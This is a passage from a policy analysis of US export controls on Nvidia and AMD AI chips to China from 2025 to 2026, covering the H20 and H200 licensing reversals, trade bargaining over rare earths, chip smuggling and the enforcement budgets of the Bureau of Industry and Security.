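The bargaining motive is clearer here than in any earlier episode. While the restrictions were still in force, Lutnick described them as a response to the missing magnet shipments, and ethane has no obvious connection with AI or codebreaking. The Wire China reports that the administration drafted the software controls without BIS's staff, who would normally assess a security risk.

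The software controls could also have served a race motive, because Chinese companies need the software to design rivals to Nvidia's chips. The administration lifted the controls after less than six weeks. But American weapons also contain rare earths, so even an official who cared only about military strength might have traded the controls for them.

### Did Washington trade the H20 as well?

The decisions on the H20 came close to important dates in the trade talks:

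| 2025 | The H20 | Trade talks |
|---|---|---|
| 9–14 April | The government requires a licence | US and Chinese tariffs climb above 100% |
| 12 May | | The two governments announce a 90-day truce |
| 23–29 May | | BIS restricts chip-design software |
| 9–10 June | | Negotiators in London agree to ease limits on rare earths and semiconductors |
| 2 July | | BIS lifts the software restrictions |
| 14 July | Nvidia says it will get licences soon | |
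| 11 August | Trump confirms the 15% payment | Trump extends the truce by 90 days |

Nvidia made its announcement on 14 July, a few days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. The next day Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." He told CNBC, in remarks quoted by Wccftech, that Biden had allowed China to buy these chips, "then we held it up", and that the administration promised in the magnets deal to resume sales. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Tells Markets Not to Worry About China Tariff Deadline* (2025).

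Five weeks earlier, on 11 June, Bessent had told senators the opposite: "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths." He cited the H20 ban as proof that the administration was getting tougher. Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025) notes that two days before his testimony, a senior official had said Washington was willing to make that trade for certain chips.

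China also disputed Lutnick's account. On 18 July its Commerce Ministry said that in early July the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and had since "taken the initiative" to allow H20 sales. Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), which translates the statement, reads it as a denial that the chip was part of the deal.

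The dates fit China's account slightly better, since the software restrictions ended 12 days before Nvidia's announcement, and Huang met Trump in between. But both sides had reasons to distort their accounts slightly. Beijing owed nothing in return if the H20 was a gift. Lutnick and Bessent were facing criticism from both parties in Congress, and could defend the decision more easily as a trade for magnets than as the result of a visit from Nvidia's chief executive. American negotiators may also have offered the H20 in London without the Chinese ever treating it as part of the bargain. In that case, Bessent's statement to the senators may have been technically true, because nobody had yet agreed to anything.

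This uncertainty makes it hard to tell a bargaining motive from a commercial one, but it matters much less for judging the race motive. A government that believed the next few years would decide who reached AGI would be unlikely to allow the sale of a million inference chips in exchange for magnets, and even less likely to allow it without getting anything in return.

### Getting China "addicted"

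The administration also argued that the sales were good policy in themselves. Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). He wanted the United States to stay one step ahead of what China could build, and said China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Huang argued that if Nvidia could not sell to Chinese developers, Huawei would win them over. Because the H20 runs CUDA, Nvidia's software, its users would find it hard to switch. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent under another name.

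Trump's argument undermines Lutnick's. If Huawei already sold an equally good chip, Chinese developers would have less reason to depend on Nvidia. Lutnick's plan required the H20 to be better than the chips Huawei could supply, which meant every sale would give China computing power it could not make itself. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at a Washington advisory firm, told Reuters that a million H20s could "significantly narrow, if not overtake" the American lead. Lutnick expected China to make 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, a fifth of that number.

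Lutnick's estimate also weakens the case for selling H20s to deny Huawei a market. If it was right, Huawei could sell every chip it made, and H20s would mostly add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips. The dependence argument, like the fear of losing foreign customers to Huawei, makes the most sense in a long contest.

Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, thought the sales would not stop Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. She told The Wire China that the sales gave China a "bridge" between its shortage of chips and its long-term goal of making its own.

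Biden's staff had also considered keeping China dependent on foreign chips. Saif Khan had recommended this before he joined the White House, as a reason to restrict chipmaking machines. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, based on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts, reports that some officials then decided dependence was no longer enough, because nobody knew what large language models might do with vast numbers of the best chips. According to WIRED, some former officials were explicitly thinking of AGI, while others were thinking of cyberattacks and biological weapons, or of the supercomputers China used to develop missiles. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, told the magazine that allowing H20 sales to China was "a unilateral surrender".

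### Fifteen per cent of sales

At a press conference on 11 August, Trump described how he had set the price of the licences. He told Huang he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release", according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). Trump asked for 20% and Huang talked him down to 15%. Fortune (2025) reports that AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip.

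The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it depended on the value of their cargo rather than on the services they used. A 15% share of revenue also depends on value. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. The administration could argue that Nvidia had agreed to pay voluntarily. The companies best placed to sue were also the ones that wanted the licences. Nvidia (2025) warned investors in an August filing that the payment might lead to litigation and noted that the government had not published any regulation requiring it.

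The payment is also hard to reconcile with a security rationale, because a chip is just as useful to the Chinese military after the US government has taken a share of the price. If the sale is harmless, there is no security reason to require a licence at all. A Trump official gave The Wire China a better defence, saying that China had previously been able to buy the H20 freely and now needed American permission. BIS could use the licences to refuse particular buyers, but it could do this without charging anybody.

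Charging for the licences also works against the dependence argument. To earn as much per chip as before, Nvidia would have to raise its price by:

1 ÷ 0.85 − 1 ≈ 18%

That would make Huawei's chips more attractive. Nvidia's profit margins were high enough to absorb the cost, but a government trying to make Chinese developers dependent on American chips would want those chips cheap.

The sums would not have mattered much to the budget either. Fifteen per cent of Nvidia's $17 billion in annual sales to China would be about $2.6 billion, less than 0.04% of federal spending. Trump's own account explains the payment best. He said Huang wanted something valuable from him, so he asked for something in return. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the next day that the government might make similar arrangements with other companies, according to The National (2025). But analysts who spoke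 to Fortune (2025) saw the deal as a one-off that came out of the trade talks.

### What China bought

Chinese companies rushed to order H20s in July, according to Reuters' sources, who also said ByteDance and Tencent were preparing applications. ByteDance denied it. The US government granted some export licences in August. That month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political tensions eased, KRDO reports.

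Actual sales that quarter were about $50 million. TrendForce reports that Kress blamed political tensions and growing competition for the lack of large orders. Total H20 revenue under the August licences was about $60 million by early 2026, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Before the ban, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in 72 days, or about $64 million a day, so the reversal produced less than one day's sales at the old rate. The government's 15% share would have been $9 million, if Nvidia paid it. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia (2026) shipped no data-centre chips of the H20's generation to China.

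Beijing had discouraged the purchases. After members of Congress proposed mandatory security features in exported chips, the Chinese government publicly asked whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia said it did not. Beijing may have sincerely feared that the US could shut the chips off, or it may have wanted to protect Huawei's sales. Lutnick had also just said on television that the US was selling the chips to get Chinese developers addicted.

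China can depend on American chips only as much as its government allows, and American officials seem to have underestimated that government's willingness to turn them down. The low sales are also evidence against the claim that China was desperate for H20s, but weaker evidence, because Chinese companies wanted the chips and their government objected. The sales are little help in judging American motives, since in July and August both Washington and Nvidia expected them to reach billions of dollars.

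### Leverage and the "nice lie"

Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, pointed out that this was far from the usual American position. He told The Wire China that China had long claimed the United States used export controls for economic leverage, and that Washington had "consistently made the case that's not true". Washington needed its allies to believe that case. Alan Estevez, Biden's head of BIS, told WIRED that he had persuaded the Dutch and the Japanese to restrict their companies by arguing that "Artificial intelligence is the future". After July 2025, a Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers for a policy that Washington was willing to trade for magnets.

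Dean Ball called the military rationale for the controls "a nice lie" and described them as economic competition. He was talking partly about the H20, which he thought the Chinese military could do without. He has a point, since an army can do a great deal with a few thousand smuggled chips. But many of Biden's officials sincerely worried about missiles and codebreaking, even if the controls did more to slow Alibaba than the army. Ball's view also gives no reason to sell the H20, because a chip that lets Chinese companies serve millions of users is well worth withholding if the aim is to stay ahead economically.

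### One motive or several

Bargaining is the only one of the four motives that could explain both the ban and the reversal. If so, the administration banned the chip to have something to trade, as Lutnick's "then we held it up" suggests. But he said this three months after the ban, when the claim made the reversal look planned. The April notice to Nvidia gave a security reason, and in June Bessent was still citing the ban as proof of toughness. Officials may have realized only during the talks that they had something China wanted.

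A commercial motive explains why the government reversed the H20 ban in July, but not why it imposed the ban in April, at a cost to Nvidia of billions of dollars. Huang could reach Trump directly, and two analysts told The Wire China that Trump's description of the H20 as old and obsolete sounded like Nvidia's private talking points. A race or military motive explains the ban but not the reversal, because the H20 was no weaker by July and neither Lutnick nor Bessent, in explaining the decision, addressed the concern about supercomputers that had justified the ban.

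Officials worried about Chinese AI probably won the argument in April, and those who cared more about trade and Nvidia's sales probably won it in July. Trump approved, or at least accepted, both decisions, which suggests that he did not think a few months' supply of inference chips would decide anything important. He said in August that none of Nvidia's competitors would match its newest chips, the Blackwell series, for perhaps five years, and that confidence gave him little reason to worry about selling China the H20.

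The administration may still have wanted to preserve a longer-term lead by selling China chips while denying it the means to make them, but its record on this is mixed. It gave up the software controls in July, then announced on 29 August that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to send chipmaking equipment to their factories in China. That rule mainly affected foreign-owned plants, so it did little to slow Huawei's suppliers.

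At the August press conference, Trump called Nvidia's Blackwell chip "super-duper advanced" and said he wouldn't make a deal for it, then added that he might if Nvidia cut its performance by 30–50%. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told The Wire China that even at half speed, Nvidia's upcoming B300 would outperform the H100, which the United States had barred from export to China since 2022. Khan said that selling unlimited numbers of such chips would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could make up for the lower speed by buying more of them.

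## Trade talks with Beijing and the H200 decision, September 2025 to mid-2026

By the end of 2025, Trump had decided against selling China even a slower version of Blackwell and had suspended a different export control in return for Chinese minerals. He had also approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which does AI arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20.

### A rule for the subsidiaries of listed firms

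On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms.

Stakes added up and passed down a chain of companies. If two listed firms each owned 25% of a company, the rule covered it. If that company owned half of another, the rule covered the second one too, even though the listed firms' combined stake in it was only:

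50% × 50% = 25%

BIS said the old standard had let listed firms deceive sellers through new companies abroad, and had forced its staff to keep publishing rules to catch them. The new rule took effect the day BIS released it, but certain transactions were exempt for 60 days.

The rule may have existed for months by then. BIS appears to number its documents by date, and this one's number begins with 250509, which would mean 9 May, three days before the Geneva truce. If so, officials held the rule back for more than four months, perhaps to protect the talks, rather than inventing it in September as something to trade.

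The rule on subsidiaries of Entity List companies did little to restrict AI chips. Sellers already needed a licence to supply the best chips to any company with a Chinese parent, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were not on the list. The rule mattered more for chipmaking machines and spare parts, because SMIC and many of Huawei's suppliers were on the list and had been able to buy through unlisted subsidiaries.

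### Rare earths and the truce in South Korea

On 9 October China announced export controls that resembled the American ones. They added five rare earths to China's control list. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that they also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths for the first time. A magnet made in Germany could need a Chinese licence if listed Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1% of its value. China's Commerce Ministry would also decide case by case whether to allow rare-earth exports for making chips of the 14-nanometre generation or finer, or for AI with potential military uses. BIS had also set a limit at the 14-nanometre generation in 2022.

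Beijing blamed Washington for the dispute, citing the subsidiaries rule among several provocations. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on "any and all critical software". China's rare-earth controls endangered AI as well as cars and missiles, because TSMC needs chipmaking machines that contain rare earths to make Nvidia's chips.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. That day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a pause in the subsidiaries rule as part of the trade negotiations, according to Fox (2025), in *BIS Imposes One-Year Suspension of the “Affiliates Rule”*. The White House issued a fact sheet on 1 November, the law firm Paul, Weiss reports. China would suspend its October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. National Law Review describes the licences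 as effectively removing some controls from 2023.

China also promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year. The published terms put no limit on either country's AI development, whereas someone afraid of superintelligence might have offered chips in return for slowing down.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) does not mention China, minerals or trade. The bureau wrote only that it would keep evaluating American security interests during the suspension. But it scheduled the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026, so Beijing knew what would happen if the truce ended.

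A year later the two governments extended their suspensions together:

| Suspended measure | Government | First suspension ran to | Extended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiaries rule | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and related goods | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

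The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) again gives no reason. China did give a reason for a related suspension, of its export controls on 16 American organisations. A ministry spokesperson said that it carried out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

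BIS's reversal is direct evidence of bargaining. In September it had called the old standard "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security", and six weeks later it went back to that standard. The threat from unlisted subsidiaries had not changed in that time, but China had threatened to cut off materials that American industry needed.

The suspension is weaker evidence against a race motive. A government racing to AGI would be very reluctant to trade AI chips for minerals, but the suspended rule barely affected AI chips, and such a government would also have needed the rare earths to keep chip factories running. The suspension made chipmaking machines easier for China to get, so it is stronger evidence against the idea that the administration was preserving a longer lead by selling China chips while denying it those machines.

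China seems to have got the better terms. Most of its October controls had not yet taken effect, while the American rule had been in force for 42 days. Beijing also kept its April 2025 licence requirement for seven other rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in the strongest magnets, so it could still slow supplies.

### Keeping Blackwell out of the deal

On his way to Busan, Trump said he might discuss Blackwell with Xi. After the meeting, he said they had talked about chips but not Blackwell. A few days later, he told CBS that the United States would not let other countries have the most advanced chips. His policy was narrower than that. He kept Blackwell from China, but the Commerce Department approved sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates the same month.

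Nvidia had wanted to sell China the B30A, a chip with half the computing power of its B300. According to The Wall Street Journal, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick all advised Trump before the summit against allowing the sales. Greer was negotiating the trade deal and Lutnick had defended the H20 sales in July, so the opposition extended beyond officials who opposed all chip sales.

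Blackwell was probably the most valuable thing Trump could have offered. If he had regarded chip controls purely as something to trade, he would have had every reason to find out what Xi would offer in return. The refusal therefore suggests that he or his advisers considered some controls non-negotiable, but it does not show why. Concern about AGI, concern about Chinese weapons, or simply a wish for American companies to have the best product could each have led them to withhold Blackwell.

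The refusal also cost Nvidia little at first, because it could sell every Blackwell chip it made to other customers. Trump could still offer the chip later, since neither he nor BIS published a rule preventing it.

### Trump approves the H200

On 8 December, less than six weeks after the summit, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would receive 25% of the sales. He said that he had told Xi and that Xi had "responded positively". The deal excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

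Nvidia introduced the H200 in 2023. It has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. The comparison below includes the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model answering one user:

| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 148 | 989 | 2,250 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 36,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 180 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
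| Tokens a second in the example | 57 | 69 | 114 |

The H200 is only 20% faster than the H20 at reading a model from memory, but it is 6.7 times as fast at arithmetic, which matters most for training. Some had defended sales of the H20 on the grounds that it was a chip for using AI rather than developing it, a defense that could not apply to the H200. A company would need about 2.3 H200s to match the arithmetic speed of one B200, so excluding Blackwell chips such as the B200 from the deal protected the American lead only if the number of H200s stayed small.

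Until October 2023, China could legally buy the H800, which matched the H200's computing speed but had less memory and slower connections between chips. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales therefore undid the 2023 rule for this class of chip and went somewhat further.

Trump's stated reasons were economic. He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the agency's press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Neither mentioned AGI, or the plateau in AI progress that Brookings assumed when it defended the decision two months later.

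Bloomberg described a more strategic discussion inside the White House, in which officials considered options from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei. They settled on the H200 partly because they thought Huawei already offered comparable systems, and because the chips Chinese customers could buy would remain about 18 months behind those available to Americans.

If that account is right, the officials cared about keeping a lead but thought 18 months was enough. This is the "sliding scale" approach that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. The approach fits a long contest over market share much better than a race to AGI. Someone who expected AI to improve itself soon might be content with an 18-month lead in models, but an 18-month gap between chip generations does not guarantee that lead.

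Jensen Huang was the most important advocate of the sale. He had lobbied Trump intensively, and in April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks also argued that American chips would weaken Huawei.

Most former officials were appalled. Sullivan said that China's main problem was a shortage of advanced computing power and that Trump was solving it for them. Eric Hirschhorn, who ran BIS under Obama, called it a terrible mistake to give up security for trade advantages. On the day of the announcement, the Justice Department revealed a case against smugglers who had tried to send H100s and H200s to China.

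Neither government named anything that China gave in return for the H200, though Hirschhorn assumed that the United States got something. The sale may have helped preserve the truce, since Trump was planning to visit Beijing in the spring. But the only announced payment would come from Nvidia. The decision therefore looks less like bargaining than the suspension of the subsidiaries rule does. It looks more like a favour to Nvidia, which had asked persistently and was willing to pay.

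### Why the chips had to pass through America

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule also named AMD's MI325X, which performs at most about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

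1,307 × 16 = 20,912

Officials evidently set the limit just high enough to include AMD's chip. The B200 exceeds both limits.

A seller could send China no more than half the volume of chips it supplied to American customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026), and it had to certify that the exports would not leave American buyers short. The Chinese customer needed procedures for screening its own customers. Baker McKenzie adds that the seller had to provide safeguards against remote users misusing the chips.

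The supply conditions addressed one objection that someone with a race motive might raise, that every chip sold to China is one an American developer cannot have. They did not address the larger objection, that the sales give China more computing power than it would otherwise have, even if American companies get all the chips they want.

BIS also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to ship the chips to America for testing. At the same time, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they entered the country. Routing the chips through the United States avoided the constitutional problem with the H20 payment, because the charge now fell on imports rather than exports.

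The simplest explanation for requiring H200s to pass through the United States on their way to China is that officials wanted the tariff. Covington (2026) notes that BIS kept its presumption of denial for the same chips when a company exported them from abroad, so the stricter policy still applied to an identical H200 shipped directly from Taipei to Shanghai. Testing the chips in the United States could have served security if officials feared that Nvidia would send chips that were faster than it had declared, but a laboratory in Taiwan could have done the same test.

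### What Commerce approved and what arrived

By late February 2026 Nvidia had not sold a single H200 under the new policy. By May Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was holding up deliveries.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records that November. They show that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved about 880,000, or 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS may have refused the rest or still been considering them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives these figures from tables dated 11 May:

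| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

These add up to 572,000, so about 308,000 approved chips went to buyers not on this list. The repeated 75,000 suggests BIS set a limit for each licence, though ByteDance and Tencent could get twice as many by buying from both companies.

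In January 2025, BIS thought a leading American cluster contained about 120,000 H100s. It later cleared Tencent to buy 150,000 chips at least as fast. Epoch AI's estimates imply that all Chinese companies owned the equivalent of roughly 750,000 to 800,000 H100s in total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. If every approved chip had arrived, that total would have more than doubled.

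The approvals are hard to reconcile with a military motive. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, so BIS did not always ignore an existing warning. But although BIS had argued since 2022 that civilian companies could not be trusted to keep chips from the army, in 2026 it accepted those companies' own screening procedures.

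In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 licences. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve sales despite objections from other departments, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those departments could have appealed, ultimately to the President, but Trump had already announced that he wanted the sales.

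Kessler may only have been carrying out Trump's decision, so the report is weak evidence of his own beliefs. It does show that other departments still had concerns, and that the agency responsible for restricting chips was now in a hurry to approve sales.

Nvidia eventually sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. If the tariff applied to that whole amount, the government earned about $600 million, far more than it could have made from the H20. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped these shipments. She did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

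Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion, which pays for only 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in other quarters or not yet counted them as sold, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

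### How Beijing saw the race

The Chinese government had now turned down American chips twice. The H20 was slow enough at arithmetic that Huawei could offer something similar, which could explain the government's suspicion of it. But the H200 was much better than anything Chinese factories could make in large numbers, and Chinese companies badly needed more computing power.

At full speed, 600,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the framework's threshold for controlling a model, in about two days:

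10²⁶ ÷ (600,000 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 169,000 seconds

A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first country to reach it would win for good, would have wanted H200s immediately and could have gone back to helping Huawei later. By keeping the chips out, Beijing acted as if the contest would last long enough for a domestic chip industry to matter more than a year or two of faster AI progress.

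There are other explanations. Beijing may have had the same security worries it had about the H20, or it may have been holding out for Blackwell. Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, so they needed the chips in Hong Kong less urgently.

Beijing did not refuse the H200 entirely. The 10,000 chips that some companies reportedly received would take almost four months to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed. That many chips are enough to train a strong model but far too few to serve hundreds of millions of users. Officials may have wanted to give developers the minimum they needed for training and make them use Chinese chips for everything else. A government could adopt that policy while taking AGI quite seriously.

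Either way, Beijing had again blocked the dependence on Nvidia that Sacks and Lutnick hoped to create, which supports Tarun Chhabra's view that China would build its own chips whatever Washington did. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) refers to Sacks's comment that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. Bloomberg published the comment in December, a month before BIS issued the rule, so the administration went ahead with the sales after its own AI adviser had said publicly that their main strategic rationale might not hold.

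## Money and staff for stopping chip smuggling, 2022 to 2025

Congress gave BIS $191 million for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2025 (October 2022 through September 2025) to license and police all dual-use exports. Before the April 2025 ban, Nvidia took in that much from H20 sales to China every three days. Smugglers probably took hundreds of thousands of chips better than the H20 into China in 2024 and 2025.

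Enforcement is a useful test of how much a government cares about a restriction, because it is cheap compared with the restriction itself. By the time of the ban, China had bought almost $18 billion of H20s, with the arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At that price, the sales Nvidia gives up for each H100's worth of computing power kept from China come to:

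$18 billion ÷ 220,000 ≈ $82,000

In 2025 BIS asked for an extra $106 million a year for enforcement. To be as cost-effective as the ban, that money would have to stop:

$106 million ÷ $82,000 ≈ 1,300 H100s a year

That is about 1% of what smugglers probably took in 2024. The H20 is better at inference than its arithmetic speed suggests, but even if each H20 counted for five times as much, the agents would need to stop only about 5%.

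Enforcing a chip ban costs less than the ban itself, so a government that thought a lead in AI would be decisive should have been eager to pay for enforcement. So should a government worried about weapons, since a weapons laboratory needs few chips and a small leak could supply it. Neglecting enforcement is therefore evidence against both motives. But politicians may find the ban easier, because Nvidia's shareholders pay for it, while enforcement needs taxpayers' money and a vote in Congress.

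### A shell company in Malaysia

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a case that The Information uncovered by interviewing smugglers. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that Nvidia's inspectors would find the chips where they were supposed to be. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

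Other smugglers relabel their shipments as tea or toys. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most to set up, but exposing one can take investigators years.

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers and sell the servers, sometimes through several resellers. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have little reason to find out where their servers end up. BIS can fine companies without proving they knew about a violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that the agency is reluctant to do so.

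### What BIS asked for and what Congress gave

| Fiscal year | Date of request | Amount requested | Amount Congress gave | New enforcement positions requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | March 2022 | $199.5 million | $191 million | 24 |
| 2024 | March 2023 | $222.4 million | $191 million | 2 |
| 2025 | March 2024 | $223.4 million | $191 million | 7 |
| 2026 | May–June 2025 | $303 million | $235 million | 226 |

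The first request, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2023 President's Budget Request* (2022), came seven months before the first chip rule. Of the 145 new positions it proposed, 114 were for an office that screens foreign technology coming into the United States, not exports.

Congress refused both budget increases the Biden administration sought after the October 2022 rule, but the administration had asked for very little. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2024 President's Budget Request* (2023) sought $31 million more than the year before. Of this, $17 million was to cover inflation, and the rest was for data systems and the office that screens foreign technology.

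In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Politico Pro (2023) that she wanted a "more muscular" Bureau of Industry and Security and would later make "a big budget ask". Three months later the administration asked for only $1 million more than it had the previous year. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) requested $8 million and six positions for staff abroad, compared with $8.9 million and ten positions for carrying out Biden's executive order on AI.

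GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the BIS budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, a rise of 52% after inflation. Raimondo said the budget had not changed in a decade, and Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told Congress the same, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. They were wrong about the total, but more than half of the new positions went to the office that screens foreign technology. The part of BIS that writes rules and reviews licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although it processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013.

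Grunewald and Fist put the enforcement budget at $55 million in 2024 and argue that it had shrunk after inflation. Their figure matches only the part of the budget that the government classes as defence-related. The whole budget was $86 million, up from $69 million in 2021. That is still small compared with smuggling profits, which they estimate at about $140 million from just three reported deals.

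### One officer for Southeast Asia

BIS posts export control officers abroad to visit buyers and check that American goods are where they should be. In 2025 it had 12, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, New Delhi, Singapore, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. According to Grunewald and Fist, a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They also cite a report that BIS had only two Mandarin speakers on staff in May 2024.

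The March 2024 request would have done little to stop chip smuggling. BIS asked to keep officers in Finland and Taiwan and add some in Central and South America, but did not mention Malaysia or Singapore. Newspapers had not yet reported large-scale chip smuggling through Southeast Asia, though in October 2023 Grunewald and Fist had estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would take more than 12,500 chips to China in 2024.

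BIS was also short of investigators at home. It had about 150, and its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI agents doing similar work. The BIS agents' cases covered guns for Haiti and aircraft parts for Iran as well as chips.

### The 59% increase Trump requested

The Trump administration requested $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, a 59% increase and the largest increase in the agency's history, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Of the extra $112 million, $106 million was for enforcement, including 193 more agents and 18 more officers abroad. Axios (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, defended the request before Congress in June 2025.

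The reasons for enforcement also changed. In 2023, BIS said its agents prioritized weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and military diversion. In 2025, it was also worried that China would use smuggled chips "to leapfrog American companies in artificial intelligence". This concern fits either a race motive or a commercial one.

The House Appropriations Committee's bill included the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). The Senate's committee approved $211 million on 17 July (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). That day, Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, who was sponsoring an anti-smuggling bill, called AI competition "a race against time" (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Lawmakers target chip smuggling*, 2025). Congress settled on $235 million, an increase of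 23% (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026).

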